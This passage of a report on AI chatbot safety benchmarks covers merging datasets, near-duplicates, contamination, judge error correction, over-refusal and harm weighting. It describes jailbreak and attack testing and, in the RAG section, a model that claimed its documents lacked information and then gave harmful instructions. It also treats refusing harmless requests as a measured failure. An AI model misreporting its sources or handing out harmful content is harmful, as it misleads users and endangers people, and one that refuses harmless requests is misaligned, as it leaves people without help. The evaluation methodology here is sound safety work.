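The agent that removes duplicates usually set the similarity threshold at 0.9, which left too many similar prompts, so Zhu and colleagues also had to lower it to 0.75. The four days of automatic work therefore depended on choices people had made beforehand, and they don't include the time spent designing the system.

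The largest change is in the filter. Like Li and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues removed harmless prompts, but they also removed any prompt that produced no unsafe answer when they tried it on a random set of models. They wanted a benchmark that separates models clearly, and the safest and least safe models they tested were more than 30 points apart.

The violation rate on the filtered set isn't a good estimate of how a chatbot will perform in ordinary use, because the filter removes prompts that other models handled safely. Suppose a chatbot fails on 100 of 10,000 prompts, a rate of 1%. If the filter removes 9,000 prompts and all 100 failures are among the 1,000 left, the rate rises to 10% although the chatbot hasn't changed. The filtered set is better for ranking products, but the unfiltered set is better for estimating how often users will see a harmful answer, provided its prompts resemble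 the ones they send.

#### GuardZoo: new labels for every item

GuardZoo tests guardrails, the filters that check a chatbot's conversations for harmful content. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, built it from nine datasets. They matched similar categories to get a list of 19, then merged those that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, leaving 15.

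Mo and colleagues then relabelled all 32,460 samples rather than translating the old labels into the new categories, because the old categories didn't match the new ones neatly and some datasets had only marked items as safe or unsafe. Three models from different companies classified each sample as safe or unsafe and assigned the unsafe ones to categories. They used models from different companies to keep any one developer's idea of safety from determining the labels.

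The three models agreed completely on 20,133 samples, and their shared answer became the label. The other 12,327 samples (38%) went to trained annotators, who had definitions and examples to work from. GuardZoo describes its dataset as human-annotated, but people decided the labels for only this 38%. In the rest, any mistake that all three models shared could have remained.

Unlike SALAD-Bench, GuardZoo lets a sample belong to several categories, and 35% of the unsafe samples do. It also keeps 16,037 safe samples alongside 16,423 unsafe ones, so testers can measure false alarms.

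A chatbot tester could reuse GuardZoo's prompts but would have to judge their chatbot's answers themselves, because many of the labels apply to a whole recorded conversation, including an earlier model's answer. If the tester's chatbot answers the same prompt differently, the old label may be wrong.

### The case for reuse

The most obvious reason to combine datasets is wider coverage, and some evidence supports it. The broadest of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety covers five of the six risk categories, and together they cover all six. The benchmarks differ much more in their prompts than in their categories. Zhu and colleagues compared four existing benchmarks and found that about 30% of the prompts in each were redundant, rising to 40% for AIR-Bench. They present this as a fault, but it also means that most of the prompts in each benchmark had no close match in the others.

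A better reason to use several sources comes from experiments by Mo and colleagues, who trained guardrails on samples from seven of GuardZoo's nine sources. They then tested the guardrails on unused samples from those seven and on the other two sources. Four ordinary guardrails had F1 scores between 90 and 92 on the familiar sources and between 37 and 66 on the unfamiliar ones. The F1 score combines the share of unsafe samples a guardrail catches with the share of the samples it flags that are actually unsafe. The two groups of sources may contain different proportions of unsafe samples, which could explain part of the drop. Even so, a tester who used only the familiar sources would have thought these guardrails much better than they were.

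SALAD-Bench covers more of AIR-Bench's categories than HarmBench does, but this is weaker evidence because its builders could generate questions for any category on their list. Combining old datasets also doesn't guarantee enough material on every subject. GuardZoo draws on nine sources but has only 70 samples labelled solely as child abuse, compared with 2,259 for hate speech, discrimination and harassment.

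Reusing datasets can also allow comparison with earlier results. This was the main purpose of HELM Safety, because developers had reported results on different benchmarks and many models had no public score on some of the five benchmarks it combines. Running all 24 models on all five filled those gaps. Kaiyom and colleagues also chose the same 24 models as AIR-Bench's leaderboard, so readers can see whether a model does well on both.

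A combined dataset mostly gives up comparability with published results. Once builders have removed some of AdvBench's requests and changed the judge, a score on the rest isn't an AdvBench score. If builders record where each prompt came from, a tester can score the remaining AdvBench requests separately, though the result will still be only roughly comparable with older ones. For a buyer who mainly wants to compare products with published results, a suite is the better choice.

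Other people have already examined the prompts in an older dataset, and some evidence suggests that this helps. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of people who build and use tests of this kind, some participants who had reused datasets reported finding labelling errors in them. Souly and colleagues' count of repeated bomb requests in AdvBench is another example. But published criticism doesn't correct the copies already in use, so a combined dataset benefits only if its builders look for such criticism and act on it.

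Reusing datasets plausibly lowers costs, but the evidence is thin. SafetyFlow took four days, but more than half of its starting material was generated or scraped, so that time reflects automation more than reuse. GuardZoo gives a better idea of the labour involved. If an annotator needs two minutes per sample, labelling the 12,327 disputed samples would take about 410 hours, compared with about 1,080 hours for all 32,460. This large saving comes from using models as labellers, which would help with new prompts too. Reuse may also create legal problems. Of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, 15 prohibit commercial use and another 15 had no stated licence.

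Combining datasets from several teams should also reduce the effect of any one team's blind spots. A participant in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* described building a dataset about social stigmas. His team collected stigmas by asking people and reading earlier papers, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A team in another country would probably have kept different ones. This argument assumes that the teams differ. Merging ten English-language datasets written by researchers with similar backgrounds would do little for a user who writes in Hindi. If one model writes most of the questions, as in SALAD-Bench, patterns in its writing will affect the dataset more than the variety of the other sources.

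Another plausible but unproven argument for reuse is that a company can't easily make its own chatbot look good with prompts that other people wrote. But the company can still choose which datasets to include. Suppose a chatbot's violation rates on ten public datasets are 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 10%. The average is 5.5%, but a company that used only the three datasets with the lowest rates could report an average of 2%. Reuse protects against this only if someone, preferably someone who doesn't sell a chatbot, sets the rules for choosing datasets before seeing the results.

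All these advantages depend on the quality of the original datasets, since merging them can carry over wrong labels, outdated prompts and prompts that models have already seen in training.

### Why the growth in reuse doesn't prove quality

Reuse has become much more common. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024 (57.6%) took at least some of their material from older datasets, up from 10 of 43 (23.3%) in 2023. Ten of the 34 consisted entirely of older data, while the other 24 mixed old and new, for example by putting existing prompts into templates or having a language model expand them.

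Röttger and colleagues suggest that the shift is a sign of a maturing field. That may be right, but researchers also had more datasets to borrow from, as the review's list grew from 42 at the end of 2022 to 85 a year later. Reuse would probably have grown even if researchers' opinion of the older datasets had stayed the same. Some may also have reused prompts because it was quicker, or because reviewers expected to see familiar datasets.

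Popular datasets are not always suitable, as with the sentence-completion datasets that developers were still using in 2024. The same prompts can also pass through several generations of datasets. SALAD-Bench took 189 questions from Do-Not-Answer, and SafetyFlow then drew on both, so some of those questions could enter its starting collection through either dataset. Each new dataset raises the count of reuse, even though no one else has checked the questions.

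The review did not assess quality, so its figures can't show whether combined datasets are better. A fair test would run the same chatbots on a combined dataset and a newly written one of the same size, then compare how well each predicted the failures that users later encountered. Without such a test, a buyer has to examine the particular dataset on offer.

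## Checking a combined dataset and deciding when to write new prompts

A team can find most faults in a combined dataset by reading the prompts and documentation before paying for a test run. Duplicates are worth checking for first, because they limit how much information the dataset can provide.

### Near-duplicates

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, compared each prompt in AdvBench and HarmBench with the others in the same dataset and counted it as a duplicate if at least one was similar enough. There is no agreed similarity threshold, so they tried several and used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for comparison. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were duplicates. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with almost 94% of the problems in a GSM8K sample of the same size. HarmBench had fewer duplicates, 16% at 0.85, but the GSM8K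 sample used for comparison had only 3.5%.

A chatbot that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others, so ten versions give much less information than ten different requests. Suppose a dataset has n prompts in groups of m similar ones, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of r. The effective sample size is the number of unrelated prompts that would give an equally precise result:

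effective size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The table applies this to 500 prompts in groups of ten. The last column is the 3/n upper limit on the failure rate of a chatbot that passes every prompt.

| Correlation r | Effective size | Approximate upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 179 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 91 | 3.3% |
| 0.8 | 61 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 50 | 6.0% |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, a way of calculating margins of error when questions are related. The top and bottom rows match the paper's two extremes: no correction is needed if the scores within a group are unrelated, and each group counts as one observation if they always agree.

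A tester can estimate r from a trial run. Suppose a chatbot fails on 10% of all prompts, but when it fails on one prompt in a group, it also fails on 55% of the others. Then r = (0.55 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) = 0.5. A chatbot that passes everything gives no information about r, so the tester has to use a value from a weaker model or cautiously count each group as one prompt. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual margins of error are unreliable for small sets of related questions, and uses a Bayesian model of the groups instead.

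#### Removing them

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, merged seven public sources to test 15 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The sources included HarmBench, StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and WildChat, a log of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers put all the prompts into one format and recorded where each came from. After dropping empty, non-English, very short and very long prompts, they removed near-duplicates by estimating the Jaccard similarity of each pair:

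similarity = words in both prompts ÷ words in either prompt

About 43,000 prompts remained. They set aside 2,000 of these for later tests. They also held out four whole datasets (AdvBench, SALAD-Bench, SimpleSafetyTests and WildJailbreak) to test whether their results would hold on prompts from other sources.

Holding out whole sources is good practice, but datasets with different names can share prompts. SALAD-Bench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench all contain requests from AdvBench, so the held-out datasets overlap with one another and probably with the main pool. A checker should search for matches between the main pool and the held-out sources as well as within each. Knowing how many near-duplicates the builders removed also helps, but *Chain of Risk* doesn't give that number.

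Counting shared words is quick, but it can miss duplicates and delete distinct prompts. The two requests for a sick note quoted earlier share three of 16 words, a similarity of 0.19, while the questions about taking ibuprofen and paracetamol with alcohol share five of seven, a similarity of 0.71. A threshold of 0.7 would keep both requests for a note and delete one of the drug questions. Comparing sentence vectors would match the two requests but could still treat the drug questions as duplicates. In the most serious categories, a person should read the pairs near the threshold.

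Some near-duplicates are deliberate. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test of requests that could have a good or a bad purpose, deleted prompts whose wording overlapped too much with others. It then added four paraphrases of each ambiguous prompt to test whether rewording changes the answer. A tester should keep paraphrases like these but count them as a group. With five versions of each request and r = 0.5, 500 prompts have an effective size of about 167.

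### Conflicting labels

After removing duplicates, the checker can compare how the sources define harm. Only 79 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed (38%) explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, external regulations or social standards. The others used their own definitions, so two sources can label the same text differently.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) had three safety classifiers label the same chatbot answers. For questions about fraud and scams, WildGuard flagged 16.2% of the answers, LlamaGuard 14.8% and ShieldGemma only 0.2%. ShieldGemma flagged the most answers about explosives, so it isn't lenient on every topic, but none of its four policies deals specifically with fraud. A dataset labelled with ShieldGemma would mark most fraud as safe, and a team that merged it with one labelled by WildGuard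 would get contradictory labels.

Filing errors matter most when the team reports each category separately. At SALAD-Bench's 94.3% agreement, about 11 questions in a category of 200 may belong elsewhere. Suppose 11 questions in the self-harm category are actually about fraud, and the chatbot answers every real self-harm question safely but fails on four of the fraud questions. It would appear to have a 2% failure rate on self-harm, and its developer would look for a weakness that isn't there. Self-harm questions misfiled under other categories are harder to notice, because they are counted in those categories' totals.

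Prompts that correctly share a label can still need opposite responses. Li and colleagues' instructions to SALAD-Bench's labelling models give "I want to kill myself" as an example of self-harm. A request for a method of suicide would go in the same category. A chatbot should decline to provide a method, but refusing to talk to someone who wrote the first message would be a serious failure.

The usual sign of conflict is a pair of near-duplicate prompts with different labels, so the search for duplicates also produces a list of conflicts. The remedy is to write one definition per category and have two people relabel each prompt in the important categories without seeing the old labels. Keeping the original label and source on file lets anyone rerun the scores without the disputed prompts.

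### Prompts chosen because models failed on them

The documentation should explain how the builders chose the prompts. For example, SALAD-Bench's 5,000 attack questions are the most successful 2% of about 240,000 candidates, so an 80% failure rate on them doesn't mean that 80% of attacks succeed in general.

Keeping only the prompts on which a chatbot failed also selects for failures that happened by chance. Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance of failing on each of 10,000 prompts, and a builder keeps the 1,000 or so on which it failed. Its failure rate on those prompts is 100% at selection, but would be about 10% if the builder ran them again. A developer could present this fall as an improvement even though nobody had changed the chatbot. The fall would be smaller with real prompts, because some are reliably hard.

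A team can still use a selected set to compare products if none of those products was used to select the prompts. The team should report the result separately and never average it with the rate on ordinary prompts. To estimate how often attacks succeed, it needs to either test a random sample of the candidate prompts from before the selection or apply the attacks to its own base prompts.

Filters unrelated to model failures can also bias a dataset. *Chain of Risk* dropped very long prompts because they make answers and judgments less reliable. That is reasonable, but people in distress sometimes write long messages, and a dataset filtered this way will contain few of them.

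### Saturated prompts

Merging several old datasets doesn't make any of their prompts harder. In Golchin and Wetter's baseline test of ten models, requests in their original wording succeeded on average 3.9% of the time on AdvBench, 3.5% on StrongREJECT and 10.6% on HarmBench. With averages this low, it is hard to show that one careful model is better than another.

The problem extends well beyond safety tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation. The analysis measured saturation by how closely the leading models' scores bunched together, which can happen well below the maximum score. It found that 54.5% of the benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, so choosing a recent benchmark helps only a little.

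*Chain of Risk* shows that even a large pool of prompts can give models nearly identical scores. Two judges rated each answer from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe) on 20 safety principles. Across 41,000 prompts, the 15 models' average ratings all fell between 1.009 and 1.086. Averaging across principles explains some of this, because an answer with a 5 on one principle and a 1 on the other 19 averages only 1.2. When the researchers used only the worst principle for each answer, the models' averages ranged from 1.10 to 1.74. A checker who sees similar scores should look at the severe failures before discarding the prompts.

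A simple test is to run the dataset on two models that are known to differ, such as a small older one and a strong current one. If the gap between their scores is smaller than the margin of error, the dataset can't separate products that are closer together. Many researchers skip this kind of check. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

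Saturated prompts, which nearly every current model refuses, are still worth including in small numbers. If the candidate doesn't refuse one, something is wrong with the candidate. About a hundred are enough for a pass-or-fail check, and the team can spend the rest of its budget on harder prompts.

### Prompts that models have already seen

Contamination, where a model has been trained on the test prompts, can make the model look safer than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guard models, which filter harmful messages, on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the published prompts, at 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. With 145 prompts, the margin of error on the lower figure is about eight points either way, so chance can't explain the gap.

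Contamination may explain part of the difference in results, but the two sets also differed in style. The published prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones hid the harm in a professional setting. A filter trained on neither set could still have done much worse on the new one. To isolate contamination, a tester needs to pair each old prompt with a new one that matches it in topic, tone and difficulty. If the chatbot does clearly worse on the new prompts, it has probably learned the old ones.

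Developers who control the training data can search it for test prompts. *HARC* (2026), a paper on a method of safety training, reports that PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset used to train one of its comparison models, shared topics with the attack tests but no exact prompts. The dataset could still contain paraphrases of them. *Chain of Risk*, by Li, Hou and colleagues, takes test prompts from the same dataset. A model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF would have an advantage in that test, and an outsider might never know that the model had been trained on it.

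Training a chatbot to refuse every request in AdvBench makes it safer against those requests, but its AdvBench score then shows only that the training worked on AdvBench. Buyers of commercial models can't inspect the training data, so they should assume it includes any popular public dataset and also test the model on unpublished prompts.

### Licences and terms of use

A combined dataset has to satisfy the licences of all its sources, and these can conflict. RAG-Safety-Bench uses text from Wikipedia, whose licence requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to credit the source, note the changes and use the same licence. Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore released the benchmark under Wikipedia's licence, which permits commercial use. A team couldn't publish a merged dataset under that licence if another source prohibited commercial use. Keeping the sources in separate files, each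 with its own licence, avoids much of this problem.

An organisation that plans to send thousands of harmful prompts through a paid account should get the provider's permission first. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service and risked a ban.

### Missing languages and missing users

Some faults cannot be fixed with existing datasets. Most of the datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed are only in English. Merging datasets can narrow the range of languages further, as when *Chain of Risk* dropped every non-English prompt from its sources. RAG-Safety-Bench is also English-only, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that AILuminate needs to cover more languages.

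Another limitation is that a dataset's prompts reflect the style of whoever wrote them. Reviewers of *OpenSafeIntent*'s machine-written prompts thought that 92.8% sounded human, but a prompt can sound human without resembling what a worried user would type. Prompts may also lack the context of a longer conversation, since 143 of the 210 benchmarks (68%) that Yu and colleagues reviewed used only single exchanges. Conversation logs such as WildChat can supply more natural wording, and a team should label prompts taken from these logs so that it can score them separately. The logs come from people who chose to use one general chatbot and who may differ from a clinic's patients or a bank's customers.

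### The case for new prompts

The simplest argument for writing new prompts is that developers can't have already trained a chatbot on them. MLCommons keeps the prompts for AILuminate's official grades hidden and publishes separate practice prompts, so developers can prepare for the kinds of harm in the official test but not for the exact questions. Public datasets can't offer this protection, even when carefully merged. New prompts can lose it once testing starts, because the provider of a commercial chatbot receives every prompt a tester sends. Testers can reduce this risk by asking for a written promise that the provider won't train on their prompts, and by keeping some prompts in reserve.

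New prompts are also necessary when a chatbot works differently from those that older datasets were designed to test. Many organisations use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the chatbot looks up documents and uses them in its answer. To test RAG chatbots, Indira Saravanan and Fraser had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could answer. They asked five open models a balanced set of 346 questions in four conditions. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, so a lower number is generally safer.

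| Model | No documents | Documents with the answer | Related documents without the answer | Random harmless documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

All five models gave at least 2.9 times as many correct answers when a document contained the answer. The safety classifiers flagged fewer answers than one would expect from these figures, partly because some models added warnings or described historical events. The models' safety ranking, as measured by the classifiers, also changed. Qwen was the third safest without documents but the least safe when the documents contained the answer or merely covered the same topic. In one case, Qwen wrote that the documents lacked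 the information and then gave harmful instructions from its training.

The models gave the safest results with random documents, partly because they replied that they couldn't find the answer. A standard benchmark might count that as good behaviour, but the models could stop doing it as soon as someone added the wrong file to the document store. A buyer couldn't have learned this by comparing the models on plain prompts alone. Attaching documents to old prompts wouldn't have been enough either, because the test depends on knowing which passage answers which question.

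Local circumstances create similar gaps. A question about how much notice a landlord must give has different correct answers in Vienna and Chicago. Translating an American dataset into German would leave its notes on a good answer describing American law. A translated prompt about suicide has the same problem if the answer should include a local helpline.

Yu and colleagues limited a trial benchmark on mental health to teenagers in the United States because risks differ by age and region. They used a national survey of young people to estimate how common each problem was. Some of their prompts state the problem openly, while others hint at it, present it as fiction or reveal it gradually over a conversation. A charity for teenagers in Poland could copy this method, but it would need Polish figures and prompts.

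### What a new set costs

Every new set of prompts makes results harder to compare, and Röttger and colleagues argue for more standardisation. A buyer who reads that a chatbot failed on 5% of a private set can't tell whether 5% is good. Running two or three well-known models on the same prompts gives some idea, but it adds to the cost and doesn't make the result comparable with other organisations' tests.

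New prompts also need checks that users of an older dataset may already have done. The *OpenSafeIntent* team had a language model check each group of prompts, removed overlapping ones and then asked people to review the rest. The reviewers accepted all the harm labels and 97.8% of the prompts meant to be ambiguous. But the final filter was lenient because it removed a group only if every reviewer rated it poor.

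Yu and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers in their teenage benchmark. The model's grades matched an expert's exactly on 77% of 30 sampled items, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Most disagreements arose when the expert noticed a meaning that the teenager's message only implied, which is a serious weakness in a test designed partly around hints.

A new set can have the same faults as a merged one. Explosives account for 304 of the 987 questions in the full version of RAG-Safety-Bench, because Wikipedia has more usable material on that subject. The balanced version has at most 20 questions per subcategory and only five on biological weapons. If a chatbot answers all 20 questions in a subcategory safely, its failure rate there could still be about 14%. Claude models wrote the questions and judged whether the answers were correct. The benchmark leaves out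 privacy and specialised advice, including legal and medical questions, so a clinic or a housing office would still have to write prompts for much of its work.

Writing new prompts takes a lot of time. If each prompt takes 15 minutes to write and two reviewers spend five minutes each on it, 300 prompts take 125 hours, not including the time needed to judge the chatbot's answers. Few organisations have the time to write a whole benchmark this way, but many have enough to fill one gap in a combined dataset.

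### Reuse for the common core, write for a named gap

Existing prompts work best for harms that most public chatbots share, such as fraud, hate and plainly worded requests for dangerous information. Many people have already examined these prompts, and other organisations can run the same ones. New prompts are worth writing when the team can describe the gap in a sentence, such as "We have no prompts in Polish from tenants facing eviction." "We want better coverage" is too vague, because no one could tell when the gap had been filled.

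The team should then search the existing datasets and count the relevant prompts by effective size. A category with 200 prompts may still have a gap if they fall into 20 groups of very similar prompts, even where 100 unrelated prompts might be enough. New prompts are worth paying for only if a plausible result would change which chatbot the team chooses or how it sets it up. The team also needs someone who knows what a good answer looks like, such as a housing lawyer or a crisis counsellor. Without such a person, it can still try out new prompts informally and read the answers, but it shouldn't turn the answers into a score.

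New prompts can use an existing taxonomy. Indira Saravanan and Fraser adapted AILuminate's hazards instead of inventing their own, which makes their categories easier to relate to other results even though the questions are new. A team that does the same should report the new prompts separately from the reused ones and keep some of the new ones unpublished for the next product it tests.

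## Scoring the answers and reading the results

A violation rate depends on the judge as well as on the chatbot. People can read a few hundred answers, but a benchmark that applies several attacks to every prompt can produce tens of thousands. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, notes that almost every paper on jailbreaks and prompt injection gets its attack success rate from an automated judge.

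### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The judge in version 0.5 of the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark missed 17.1% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of harmless ones. Suppose it scores 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. It would flag about 83 of the harmful answers and 267 of the 900 harmless ones, or 350 in all. The benchmark would report a violation rate of 35% for a chatbot whose true rate is 10%, and about three quarters of the flagged answers would be harmless.

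If t is the true rate, m the share of harmful answers missed and f the share of harmless answers flagged, then:

observed rate = t × (1 − m) + (1 − t) × f

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (observed rate − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

For an observed rate of 35%, this is (0.35 − 0.297) ÷ (1 − 0.171 − 0.297), or 0.053 ÷ 0.532, which is about 10%.

The judge's errors also make chatbots look more alike than they are. The observed difference between two chatbots' rates is the true difference multiplied by the divisor, 0.532, so a true difference of 10 percentage points will appear as only about 5.

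Goel and colleagues tested five candidate judges before choosing this one. The last column applies the formula to a chatbot with a true rate of 10%:

| Candidate judge | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chosen) | 17.1% | 29.7% | 35% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 3% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 75.9% | 77% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 18% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 23% |

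The same chatbot could score anywhere from 3% to 77% depending on the judge, so a buyer can't compare published rates that come from different judges. A low rate may only mean that the judge misses most of the harmful answers, as candidate 2 does. Goel and colleagues gave priority to catching harmful answers and considered candidate 1 the best balance. Candidate 1 also has the largest divisor of the five, so it blurs differences the least.

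The accuracy of the correction depends on how accurately the error rates were measured. If a tester measured a false-alarm rate of 29.7% on 460 harmless answers, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, and the corrected rate could be anything from about 3% to 16%.

### Where the correction breaks down

The MLCommons judge can't have flagged 29.7% of harmless answers everywhere. If it had, even a chatbot that never gave a harmful answer would have a violation rate of about 30%, but the 39 systems in the test averaged 20.1% on plain prompts. Putting 20.1% into the formula gives an impossible true rate of −18%. Three of the systems were graded Very Good, which on MLCommons' scale means a rate of 7.7% or less. Chance can't explain a result that low, because with 1,200 prompts it would move a rate of 29.7% by only two or three points.

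This is probably because the error rates describe a different kind of answer. Goel and colleagues started from 921 items with known labels and altered them with every attack technique in the benchmark. Answers to disguised requests are often harder to judge than answers to plain ones, because the chatbot may play along with a story and leave out the harmful part. For the test that combined text with images, they gave the same judge model different instructions and checked it on answers to plain prompts. It missed 5.5% of harmful answers and flagged 9.0% of harmless ones. Judging these answers was also simpler because every prompt followed one of two templates, so the lack of attacks may explain only part of the improvement.

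The false-alarm rate can't have been constant under attack either. Two of the three Very Good systems dropped to Good, so the judge flagged at most 23.1% of their answers to attack prompts. The rate probably also depends on each chatbot's style, because the judge has more chances to make a mistake on a long, cautious answer than on a one-line refusal.

Uneven error rates also affect the Resilience Gap. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless answers to plain prompts and 25% of harmless answers to attack prompts, a chatbot that never gave a harmful answer would have a gap of 20 points, about the average that MLCommons reported. Some of the reported gap is surely real, but readers can't work out how much from the published error rates. MLCommons described the judge's error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions" and planned to lower them for version 1.0.

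### Checking the judge by hand

Testers can have people check a sample of their own chatbot's answers instead of relying on judge error rates measured elsewhere. Suppose the judge flags 80 of 1,000 answers as harmful. Two people read all 80 and find that 50 are harmful. They also read 200 of the 920 unflagged answers, chosen at random, and find that two, or 1%, are harmful. At that rate, about nine of the 920 would be harmful. The estimated share of harmful answers is therefore (50 + 9) ÷ 1,000, or 5.9%, compared with the judge's 8%.

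The 95% range for the unflagged answers runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so the true rate could be between about 5.1% and 8.3%. Nearly all this uncertainty comes from harm the judge may have missed, so any extra reading time should go to unflagged answers. Testers should check plain prompts, attack prompts and each of the most serious harm categories separately.

Goel and colleagues suggest several ways to find a judge's mistakes. Testers can keep a small, changing set of difficult cases, such as answers whose meaning depends on a "not" or that are borderline under a policy. They can reword an answer without changing its meaning and see whether the label changes. They can also choose a judge from a different company than the chatbot's, since related models may make the same mistakes. To save money, testers can add human labels only until they reach a target accuracy set in advance, which often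 takes about an eighth as many labels. A separate rubric for each prompt, as in DiagBase, can prevent some mistakes.

### Measuring over-refusal separately

A chatbot that refuses every request has a violation rate of zero. XSTest, which is part of HELM Safety, became a standard test for this problem because it mixes requests so that a chatbot does badly if it refuses everything or answers everything. But its 450 prompts may be too few to distinguish between the current models that least often refuse harmless requests. Anthropic measured refusal rates on harmless prompts of 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At those rates, even if all 450 prompts were harmless, Opus would refuse about one and Sonnet most likely none. XSTest's wording might provoke more refusals than Anthropic's prompts did, but a difference this small would still be hard to detect.

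OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues (2025), is a newer benchmark for over-refusal. The harmless prompts in Fortress can also test for over-refusal on high-risk subjects such as weapons and terrorism. Neither replaces harmless questions from the chatbot's own users. For example, a pharmacy's customers ask about overdoses for good reasons, and a tenant may need to know whether a landlord can legally cut off the heating.

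Over-refusals and harmful answers need separate scores because they affect different numbers of people and do different amounts of damage, and a combined score would hide the trade-off between them. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 harmful requests a month and 300 harmless ones that look suspicious. A stricter filter lowers the violation rate on the harmful requests from 5% to 1%, but raises the refusal rate on the suspicious-looking ones from 5% to 25%. The chatbot then gives four fewer harmful answers a month and refuses 60 more harmless requests. That may be a good trade if the four answers would have helped someone make a weapon. It is a bad one if they would have reproduced a few song lyrics, or if some of the 60 refused requests were for help with suicidal thoughts.

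### Severity and prevalence

A pass-or-fail label gives a tasteless joke and a workable plan for violence the same score. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 safety benchmarks in their review (79%) relied mainly or entirely on such labels. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled basis for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative.

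Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, show that answers with the same yes-or-no label can differ widely in toxicity. They asked two small models for insults to use against a relative in a political argument, and the judge labelled both answers as fulfilling the request. They then scored the answers with Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. One answer, an irrelevant remark about the economy, scored 0.04, while the other, a list of abuse, scored 0.90.

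Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm users are exposed to. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, one trivial answer and one severe answer have the same average as two moderate ones. Testers who rate severity should therefore report how many answers fall at each level and leave out the average.

#### Weighting by how often people ask

Even a high failure rate may affect few people if hardly anyone asks about the subject. Yu and colleagues combine the two figures like this:

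estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real messages that fall into the category. Yu and colleagues took it from the conversations in WildChat, and took refusal rates from AIR-Bench results. The table gives their figures for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, with the result converted to a count per 100,000 messages:

| Harm category | Benchmark requests refused | Share of WildChat messages | Estimated failures per 100,000 messages |
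|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 81.1% | 0.05% | 9 |
| Hate and toxicity | 68.2% | 0.14% | 45 |
| Violence and extremism | 48.9% | 0.79% | 404 |
| Sexual content | 50.0% | 5.93% | 2,965 |

GPT-4o refused about half the benchmark requests in each of the last two categories, but the estimate for sexual content is seven times as high because people ask about it far more often.

These estimates are probably too high. AIR-Bench's prompts are requests that a law or company policy forbids, while many WildChat messages in the same category may be milder. An answer that isn't a refusal can also be harmless. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat isn't a representative sample and offer the calculation as an illustration. An organisation with its own message logs can use the shares from those logs instead of WildChat's.

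#### Adding severity

By frequency alone, self-harm hardly matters, since the table has about 314 failures on sexual content for every one on self-harm. A charity might reasonably decide that a bad answer about self-harm is more than 314 times as serious, which would put self-harm first again. Yu and colleagues therefore add a third factor:

expected harm = failure rate × prevalence × severity

They test this on copyright, where severity can be measured in money. Their imaginary platform has 1,000 daily users who each send about ten messages a day, or 3.65 million messages a year. About 1% of those messages contain a jailbreak, GPT-4 Turbo fails on 0.6% of jailbroken copyright requests, and about 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit. Multiplying these gives 0.44 lawsuits a year. At a typical US award of $31,591, the expected cost is about $14,000 a year.

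Most of the awards in the data fell between about $345 and $2.9 million, so the yearly cost could range from about $150 to $1.3 million. The calculation also overstates the cost by treating every jailbreak as an attempt to infringe copyright, and understates it by ignoring plain requests for copyrighted text. The 0.6% is the only figure that comes from a benchmark, and measuring it more precisely would do little to narrow the range.

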